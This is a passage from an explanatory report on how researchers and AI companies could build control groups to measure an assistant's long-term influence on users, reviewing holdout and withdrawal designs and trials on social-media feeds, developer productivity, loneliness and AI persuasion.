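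Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. People sometimes asked the researchers whether their results were a quirk of cookies that survive for months. The researchers replied that ad quality predicted the changes, which a quirk of cookies would not explain, and that stronger treatments had larger effects. This is good evidence that the learning was real, but the estimates still describe people who keep their cookies, and they may not be typical users.

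An AI company could borrow the design by giving a random group a more agreeable version of its assistant for six months, then moving everyone to the same version and comparing what the two groups believe. Nobody would have to go without an assistant. The company would have to measure soon after the switch, before any difference in beliefs faded, and it would miss any influence the two versions share.

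### How holdouts leak

A hash keeps an identifier in its group permanently, but one person can have several identifiers, because people clear their cookies, use several browsers and own more than one device. Microsoft advises its experimenters to use cookie-based identifiers only for short tests, because someone who clears their cookies may be in the other group on their next visit.

In *People and Cookies*, Coey and Bailey (2016) calculated how much this distorts results. If each person has n cookies, the platform assigns every cookie separately, and each additional treated cookie has the same effect on its owner, then comparing the owners of treated and control cookies captures only 1/n of the effect of treating a person completely. This is because the two owners have, on average, the same number of treated cookies among their other n − 1, so they differ by only one. Coey and Bailey used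 Facebook's records of which cookies belonged to which user to estimate that cookie-based tests understate the effect of advertising by a factor of about three. Such tests also need two to three times as many people.

The treatment can even change how many identifiers people have. Tian, Hoban and Arora (2024) found that a retailer's retargeted ads, which follow people who have already visited its site, led people to generate additional cookies. The groups of cookies then stop being comparable, even though the original assignment was random.

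Account IDs last longer than cookies, but a person who opens a new account gets a new assignment. When the holdout is small, nearly all the resulting contamination falls on the control group. If 0.5% of users are held out, a held-out person who opens a new account has a 99.5% chance of being exposed, while an exposed person has only a 0.5% chance of being held out. At a hypothetical replacement rate of 3% of accounts per month, only about half of the original holdout would be left after two years. Using a product without logging in has a similar effect, because the software can't identify the user's account.

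Unequal dropout is harder to notice. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list survivorship bias among the hazards of long tests, along with unstable cookies, selection bias and apparent trends. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 800 who trust the assistant at 60 on a scale of 100 and 200 who trust it at 30, for an average of 54. One group gets a new version that changes nobody's trust but annoys 150 of the 200 sceptics into leaving. The average among the remaining 850 is 58.2, so the new version seems to have raised trust by about four points.

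Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether ads had driven people away from Facebook. If they had, accounts in the group with ads should have been younger on average, but they were slightly older, and the medians differed by only 11 days. The researchers also added enough hypothetical long-standing users to the ad-free group to close that gap, giving them either the lowest or the highest possible valuations, and the difference in valuations between the groups was still not significant. These checks are reassuring about dropout, but the researchers had less control over who answered the survey. In the ad-free group, 3.1% of the invitations shown led to a completed survey, compared with 2.4% in the group with ads. Weighting the answers to represent each country's users made no material difference, but weights can correct only for characteristics that Meta has recorded.

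Software failures can undermine a control group. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022) describes a shopping app that has to download a small file before it can show a new product video. The download sometimes fails, perhaps because of weak Wi-Fi, but controls don't need the file. If analysts count only the users whose download worked, they compare people who have good connections with controls who have any kind of connection. Wong and colleagues recommend logging everyone at assignment and checking at each later step whether the groups are still the expected sizes. In a holdout, a failure can also expose a control. If the app can't reach the system that stores the assignments, it uses the default setting in its code, which may be the new feature.

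A holdout can also weaken the treatment for everyone else. Some features, such as a new kind of video call, work only if both people have them. If a share f of users is held out, then even after the full launch, users with the feature can use it with only 1 − f of their contacts on average. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* includes this factor in its correction. The factor hardly matters when 0.5% of users are held out, but it would at 20%.

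Finally, the control group's version may change even if no engineer touches it, because a ranking algorithm that learns from its users keeps changing. If the same algorithm serves and learns from both groups, some of what the exposed users do will affect what the held-out users see. Keeping the two groups' data separate prevents this, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the separation can make the experiment differ from what happens after launch.

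### What a long holdout costs

The most obvious cost is lost revenue. With 14.5 million people in the ad-free group and average revenue of $3.18 per user per month, Facebook gave up around $46 million a month in 2022, or roughly $550 million a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because advertisers who couldn't reach those users would have spent some of the money on reaching others. Facebook considers the group worth having anyway. According to the 2024 working paper, the company uses it to check that its systems work as expected, and Wernerfelt told Kellogg Insight that it also helps Meta notice if it is showing people too many ads.

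Holding users back also has drawbacks that don't appear in the accounts. Engineers have to keep the old version working alongside everything the company has built since, and held-out users miss changes that the company already believes are improvements. Experimenters also have to spend time on the holdout that they could have spent on new tests.

A smaller holdout reduces these costs but gives a less precise answer. If a company has N users and holds out a share q of them, the variance of the estimated difference is

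σ² / (N × q × (1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Compared with an even split, a 5% holdout has about 5 times the variance and a 0.5% holdout about 50 times. A very large platform can tolerate this when it measures something in its own logs, such as time spent, for every user. Surveys are much less forgiving. Facebook had to send 9.6 million invitations across both groups to get its 53,000 answers, and only 13,449 of those came from the ad-free group. A company with a few million users and a 0.5% holdout might get a few hundred answers, too few to detect most changes in opinion.

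Running a small experiment for longer is a poor substitute for running a bigger one. Xu and colleagues asked LinkedIn employees whether testing a feature on 5% of users for two weeks or on 10% for one week was more likely to give a significant result. The larger test is more precise, but most chose the longer one. A long test is worthwhile only when the effect needs time to develop, and even then it may be wasted. At LinkedIn, teams mostly left long holdouts running and eventually ended them without learning anything. Xu and colleagues therefore advise starting one only to answer a clear question.

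These drawbacks partly explain why long experiments are rare. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) mentions only two long tests of single changes in the search service of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, during the period it studied. The music service Pandora ran one of the largest long experiments, keeping almost 35 million listeners in nine groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2024).

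Sigerson and colleagues give the most recent account of industry practice, based on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months. At least seven platforms run some single-feature experiments for three months or longer, but tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Teams also usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large, good or bad. The long experiments are therefore an unrepresentative sample of what platforms do to their users.

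The experts agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Their main concern was predicting business outcomes, such as how many people will still use a product daily in six months. They note that chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions. But their paper explicitly leaves out methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes, with or without a holdout. A company would need that combined effect to measure two years of an assistant's influence, so it would find less published guidance on a universal holdout than on any single test.

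### Held-out users can open a rival's product

Facebook's holdout works because its members don't know they are missing newsfeed ads, and few would look for the ads if they knew. A holdout from an AI assistant would be harder to maintain, because people would notice immediately that they couldn't use it and could open a competitor's within a minute.

Suppose a company withholds its assistant from a random control group, and 70% of that group use a rival's. If 95% of the treatment group use an assistant, the difference in uptake is 25 points. Measuring the effect of using any assistant would take 16 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in the treatment group used one and no one in the control group did. Heavy users would again be the hardest to measure, because few of them would go without an assistant.

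Withholding a single behaviour is more practical. Most users would not notice if the assistant agreed with them slightly less often, so they would have no reason to leave. Memory is harder to withhold, because people who rely on it may move to an assistant that has it. A universal holdout that kept its members on an old model would have the same problem, which would get worse with every release. Within a year or so, the users who cared most about quality would be doing much of their work with other assistants.

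In the company's own data, a held-out account that sends no messages looks like a perfect control, whether its owner has given up assistants or uses a competitor's for three hours a day. To find out which, the company would have to ask the owner, as the PLCO investigators asked their controls about PSA tests.

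## Can users become controls by switching the system off?

A company that has no unexposed users could try to create a control group by asking or paying a random half of its existing users to stop, which is called a withdrawal design. Unlike a holdout, it doesn't have to be planned years in advance, and the company can make payment conditional on avoiding rival assistants too. Random assignment makes the people who stop comparable with those who continue. But both groups have already used the assistant for years, so comparing them reveals the effects of those years only if stopping reverses them.

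### The assumption behind a withdrawal

Let T be the total influence of past use on a person's answer to some question, and let R(w) be the residue, meaning the part of that influence that remains w weeks after the person stops. If a is the answer the person would have given without ever using an assistant, someone who carries on answers a + T and someone who stops answers a + R(w). So:

difference between carrying on and stopping = T − R(w)

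The company wants to know T, and it gets T only if the residue is zero.

Suppose two years of use have moved people by 6 points. After people stop using the assistant, 4 of those points fade with a half-life of four weeks, and the other 2 are permanent. The experiment would show a difference of 2.3 points after five weeks and 3.5 after twelve. A longer withdrawal would bring the difference closer to 4 points, but no higher, because the permanent change remains in both groups.

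The residue can also be negative. If people get out of practice at a task because an assistant does it for them, those who stop using the assistant may do worse than people who never used it. T − R(w) is then larger than T, so the experiment exaggerates how much the assistant helps.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most direct test of this assumption comes from X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

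In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. Because anyone could switch feeds, researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer, and offered $2.50 for sticking to it and answering a second survey. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

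This amounts to two experiments. The first measures the effect of switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The second is a withdrawal design, which measures the effect of switching the algorithm off among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed. If switching off undid the algorithm's influence, the effects in the second experiment should be roughly the opposite of those in the first.

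| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | −7.4 (−13.0 to −1.8) | +0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
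| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction. The reported P-value for the second estimate implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the data fit poorly with a reversal of even a third of the first effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

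The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the result. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. If they had then turned the algorithm off, they would still have seen many of the accounts it had led them to. Longer-term users had presumably followed such accounts before the experiment began, and switching feeds didn't change whom they followed.

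The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers didn't observe opinions persisting in the same people. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. The two halves had also chosen different feeds to begin with, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the sample to adjust for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

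Many of the chronological users had probably seen the algorithmic feed too, because it was the default until they opted out. A first exposure might have had a larger effect. A stronger experiment would switch the algorithm on for a random group and then give everyone the chronological feed, much as Google gave both of its groups the same ads at the end. Even so, a researcher who had only tested switching the algorithm off would have found no effect on political opinions, and might have concluded that the algorithm doesn't influence them.

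### What an assistant could leave behind

Assistants don't have a list of followed accounts, so any lasting effects have to be inferred. The nearest equivalent is probably the sources and routines that people adopt on an assistant's advice. Someone who asked it to recommend economics newsletters two years ago may still read them every week. The effects of decisions last even longer. A woman who left her job after talking it through with an assistant will still have left it after a month without one, and her new colleagues may by now have influenced her politics more than the assistant ever did. Beliefs can also persist on their own, since someone convinced that nuclear power is safe doesn't need to hear the argument again each week.

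Other influences probably depend on continued use. If an assistant praises a user's ideas every evening, some of the extra confidence may fade within weeks after the user stops. Withdrawal should therefore reveal effects on mood and daily routines better than effects on settled beliefs or past decisions. A company could partly check this by asking participants at the start which of their sources, habits and decisions came from an assistant, then seeing how many remained at the end. The answers would depend on memory, and people may not know where their opinions came from.

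### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known withdrawal experiments on social media around the 2020 US presidential election. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the algorithmic feed. Those who switched used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people already followed could explain this result too. That is plausible, but their own evidence comes only from X.

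The experiment also had a problem with its control group. Guess and colleagues used that name for the people who kept the algorithm, because the chronological feed was the treatment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The original paper didn't report these changes, though it did report that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

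If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, affected only the algorithmic feed and began on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one instead of 41% less, so most of the difference would remain. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates of most of the changes are not public. A surge in misinformation after the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

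Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat is reasonable for a fixed algorithm, but readers could not have known from it that the algorithm changed partway through. The criticism applies most directly to what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues suggest it might also apply to some of the other results, but they don't estimate how much. An AI company that ran a withdrawal experiment would have the same problem if it updated its model partway through. It would need either to keep the same version for everyone who kept using the assistant or to record each change and its date.

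### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment from the same project, in which users left the platform entirely. Meta offered some users $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election and others $25 to do so for one week. Both groups left during the first week to make their experience of the study as similar as possible, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. The main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and the researchers assigned 27% of them to the longer break.

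Most people kept to the deal. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15–20% of the longer-break group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the others. The uptake difference was at least 70 points, and a holdout from an assistant would probably achieve a much smaller one.

Leaving Facebook reduced people's political participation by 0.17 standard deviations, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They also became slightly worse at recognising recent news events. Leaving had no significant effect on how polarised their opinions on issues were or on how legitimate they thought the election was, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Self-reported net votes for Trump fell by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this missed the significance threshold the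 researchers set in advance.

The largest change was in behaviour that people do largely on social media. We would expect this if withdrawal mainly detects influences that need continued use, but also if Facebook had never polarised anyone. Allcott and colleagues write that any contribution to polarisation must be either small or slow to build up. But an earlier deactivation experiment, in 2018, found that issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues argue that deactivation can affect political views because it cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which a change of feed doesn't do. The 2018 result fits that argument better than the 2020 result does.

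The break had a lasting effect on use. From the end of the paid break to late December, people in the longer-break group spent 23% less time on Facebook than the others, and 15% less on Instagram. Researchers therefore cannot get more data from each participant by having the same people alternate between using a product and going without it, because the first break changes how they use it afterward.

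What people do with the freed time also matters. Those who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, which replaced roughly a quarter of the time that comparable users spent on Facebook's mobile app. Among those who left Instagram, the figure was 57%. Allcott and colleagues describe their estimates as the combined effect of leaving the platform and doing something else instead. People who stop using an AI assistant might turn to a search engine with AI-written summaries, and few would think of that as breaking the rules.

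Recruitment was hard even with Meta's help. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The main sample was about one in 530 of those invited. Weighting can't correct such a sample for differences in how much people would mind leaving. A two-year break would also cost $2,600 per person at $25 a week, and people would probably want a higher rate to give something up for that long.

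### When people refuse to go without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. In 2025 it published an experiment in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 coding tasks they planned to do anyway. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

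That August, METR began a larger study of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) and warned against relying on them. For the ten developers who had also been in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

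The main problem was that developers avoided the AI-free condition. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

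Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 20% of the time. If the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, it will find no saving. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up.

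Lower pay could also explain the refusals. The first study paid $150 an hour and the second paid $50, and some developers might agree to work without AI for the higher rate but not the lower one. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut a lesser one. That may be right, but the tools and the pay changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. Randomly assigning the rates offered to developers would separate them. A company planning to withdraw an assistant from some users would want to know the answer, because if pay is the problem, it can offer more.

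People seem to mind losing some systems much less than others. In the X experiment, the dropout rate was only slightly higher among those who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who didn't (20.9%), even though the reward was just $2.50.

METR listed six ways forward, three of which keep a comparison with people working without AI:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules.
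- Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from choosing tasks.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make it harder to hold back particular tasks. However, even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

The other three are questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and tests of what AI agents can do alone. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but someone has to guess what would have happened without it. METR (2026) had an AI model use 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how long the tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026. METR's staff gave the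 lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from the 2025 study that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR's most recent attempt gives every participant AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids most of the recruitment problem because nobody has to work without AI. But the 1.8 doesn't include any time that Opus 4.6 already saved compared with working without AI.

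### Performance after AI is taken away

Even the developers who agreed to work without AI may have worked differently from how they would have if they had never used it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants to test what happens when people lose AI help. In each, a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar while solving a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The controls had no AI during the session, although many had presumably used it elsewhere.

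| Experiment | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, controls | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The analysis therefore lost 25% of the controls and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before they had access to AI. The difference in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant,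 so the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker for fractions than for reading.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the poorer performance.

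It isn't clear how much of the drop reflects harm done by the AI. The controls had just solved about a dozen problems on their own, while many people in the AI group had missed that practice. Some may also have been annoyed to lose the sidebar, and they had little reason to persevere because there was no reward for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes how long people expect a task to take, but their experiments don't separate this effect from that of missed practice. All three experiments lasted only about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether the drop grows with months of use or disappears after an hour's practice.

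Whatever the cause, a withdrawal design overstates the benefit of AI if people do worse just after losing it than they would if they had never had it. For example, if people solve 95% of problems with AI, 77% if they have never had it and 71% just after losing it, a withdrawal design would estimate a benefit of 24 percentage points, when the benefit compared with never having had it is 18. A similar effect may have occurred among the students in Contractor and Reyes's AI-free lab. In METR's second study, lack of practice at working without AI may have inflated the estimated speed-up while the missing tasks reduced it, and nobody knows which bias was larger.

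### What a withdrawal does measure

A withdrawal measures how continuing to use an assistant affects existing users who are willing to stop, compared with whatever they do instead. This is the right quantity for a user deciding whether to take a month off, or for a company that wants to know how a long outage would affect its customers. It can also show whether an influence depends on continued use. If users become less trusting of an assistant's medical advice within three weeks of stopping, their trust partly depended on using it regularly.

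A null result is much harder to interpret, because T − R(w) is zero both when the assistant never had any influence and when all of its influence has lasted. Surveying both groups repeatedly, for example after two, six and twelve weeks, helps a little. A widening difference suggests that some influence is fading slowly, and the company can estimate where the difference will level off. That level is the amount of influence that fades, as long as nothing else about the break changes people's answers. The permanent influence affects both groups equally at every survey, so estimating it requires people whose exposure differed from the start.

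## What control groups have studies of AI assistants used?

Most trials of AI assistants have a control group, but it rarely consists of people without AI. Depending on the trial, control participants kept a journal, played word games, chatted about travel, used another version of the same assistant, or continued using whatever they had used before.

### Trials of loneliness and companionship

In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. All nine resulting groups used the chatbot. The researchers found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

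This result can't show whether daily chatbot use affects people. If chatbot use had made all nine groups lonelier by the same amount, the trial would have found no difference between them. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but that could have happened without the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial with university students in which loneliness also fell over the semester among the controls, though less steeply than among AI users. Without the controls, the researchers might have credited the AI with the whole improvement.

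In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to talk to the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But nobody assigned them to be heavy users, and lonelier people may use chatbots more, as in Folk and Dunn's survey.

Groups that all use a chatbot can be controls for each other on narrower questions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial that had the same three kinds of topic and is quite possibly the same trial. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group, 10% in the group that chose its own topics and almost none in the non-personal group. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would turn to an AI or a person about personal issues, and support from the AI shifted these preferences. The non-personal group is a good control for this effect because its members also used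 ChatGPT every day but got hardly any emotional support from it.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half, the control group, were not asked to use a chatbot and carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365. By the end, the treatment group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

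These effects could be real but too small for most people to notice. The trial's plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations.

The French controls were also free to use AI. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they continued their usual use and privately noted the days on which they talked to an AI about personal matters. The abstract of the results reports that the intervention raised social and emotional use "substantially" but gives no figure for the controls, which readers need to interpret the result. If the treatment group had personal conversations on 20 of the 28 days and the controls on 5, for example, the trial measured the effect of only 15 extra days.

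The treatment group also spent four weeks putting their personal concerns into words, while the controls had no equivalent task, and this difference may matter more. Fréget and colleagues list rumination (going over problems without resolving them) as one way the conversations might do harm. But being told to think about one's problems every day could cause rumination even without a chatbot.

In a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester of university, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had the control group write a brief journal entry (abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Other students texted either a chatbot called Sam, which the researchers had designed to be highly supportive, or a randomly chosen first-year student. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely after the two weeks, according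 to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

In the student trial, Sam did worse than a human stranger and no better than a journal. The journal result doesn't contradict the French finding of harm, because the student trial was too small to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. If its three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups' final scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than six times the difference in the French plan.

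Smaller trials have used other controls. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a chatbot with word games and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), the comparison group used AI as usual, and people who used it more actively were more comfortable seeking personal help from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared five variants of one model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Five levels can show whether the effect grows steadily with warmth, which two can't, but comparing them can't show the effect of using a chatbot at all, because even the coldest variant is one.

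| Trial | People and length | What the controls did | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | 981, four weeks | Used the same chatbot in another mode or on other topics | The mode or the topic |
| French adults | 12,365, four weeks | Carried on as usual, with or without AI | Extra personal conversations, including the time spent on personal concerns |
| First-year students | 296, two weeks | Wrote a brief journal entry | A supportive chatbot instead of a journal |
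| Companion chatbot | 183, three weeks | Played word games | A companion chatbot instead of a neutral pastime |
| Social and emotional use | 149, five weeks | Used AI as usual | More active use |
| Warm and cold variants | 2,026, four weeks | Talked to a warmer or colder variant | The warmth of the chatbot |

The French finding that adding AI use made people lonelier gets some support from an experiment that took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people. Together, the two trials are reasonable evidence that a few weeks of heavier use can make current users slightly lonelier. However, the trials changed different kinds of use, since 84% of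 Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for productivity.

The reduction in loneliness also lasted at least two weeks after people resumed using AI. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to an assistant. If those contacts continued, the break had its own effect, and the difference between the groups is not only the influence of past AI use wearing off.

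### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, used no separate control group. They followed 67 people for a month and compared their later performance with their earlier performance. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

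Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. On new items that people then judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The experiment can't establish that the chatbot caused the decline, because people who never used it might have got worse too. By the third session, participants had done the same task many times for $8 a session, and some may have stopped trying. The items also differed between sessions. A group that judged the same items on the same dates without AI would have shown how much of the decline was unrelated to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would help identify the cause.

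Rani and colleagues' own data also give a reason to doubt lasting damage. Each session began with a test, before any contact with the chatbot that day. Accuracy on this test was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. A lasting loss of skill should have appeared there as clearly as at the end of the session. The larger decline at the end looks more like fatigue or a brief reliance on the chatbot, explanations that they also consider. It is easier to defend the conclusion that the month of practice did not measurably improve people's unaided judgement than the conclusion that it did lasting damage.

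The 21-point gain is better supported, because the same people judged the same items shortly before and after the conversation. But it probably overstates how much an ordinary assistant would help. The researchers started with 55 news items and removed the six that their system had misclassified, so participants saw only items that the chatbot had already classified correctly.

### One persuasive conversation

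The largest experiments on how AI changes opinions come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and its academic partners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a percentage scale. The treatment group then talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them to take one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

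The same experiments also included other comparisons, which gave much smaller numbers:

- A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points relative to the controls, but only 3.6 points relative to people who read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.
- An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points relative to the controls, and a March 2025 version moved them 11.8. Compared directly, the two versions differed by 3.5 points.

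In each case, the smaller number leaves out whatever effect the two alternatives share.

Persuasion experiments can also measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations averaging seven minutes had sizeable effects on political behaviour, again relative to a control group.

These experiments have very little contamination, because few people in the control group are likely to have had a nine-minute argument with a chatbot about the same issue between the first question and the last. But the controls are unexposed only to that one conversation. Any effect that years of earlier AI use have had on people's opinions is present in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

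Earlier use of assistants may also change the effect of the conversation. Someone who has already heard a chatbot's best arguments for a policy may be hard to persuade further, while someone who has learned to rely on an assistant for everything from tax to medication may be easier to persuade. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues therefore apply to British adults in late 2024 and early 2025, and the same experiment might produce different results after five more years of assistant use.

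Researchers also can't estimate cumulative influence by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. Ten conversations at 10 points each would move a person from one end of the scale to the other, which hardly ever happens, and few people seek out a political argument with a chatbot every day.

### A hidden instruction for eight weeks

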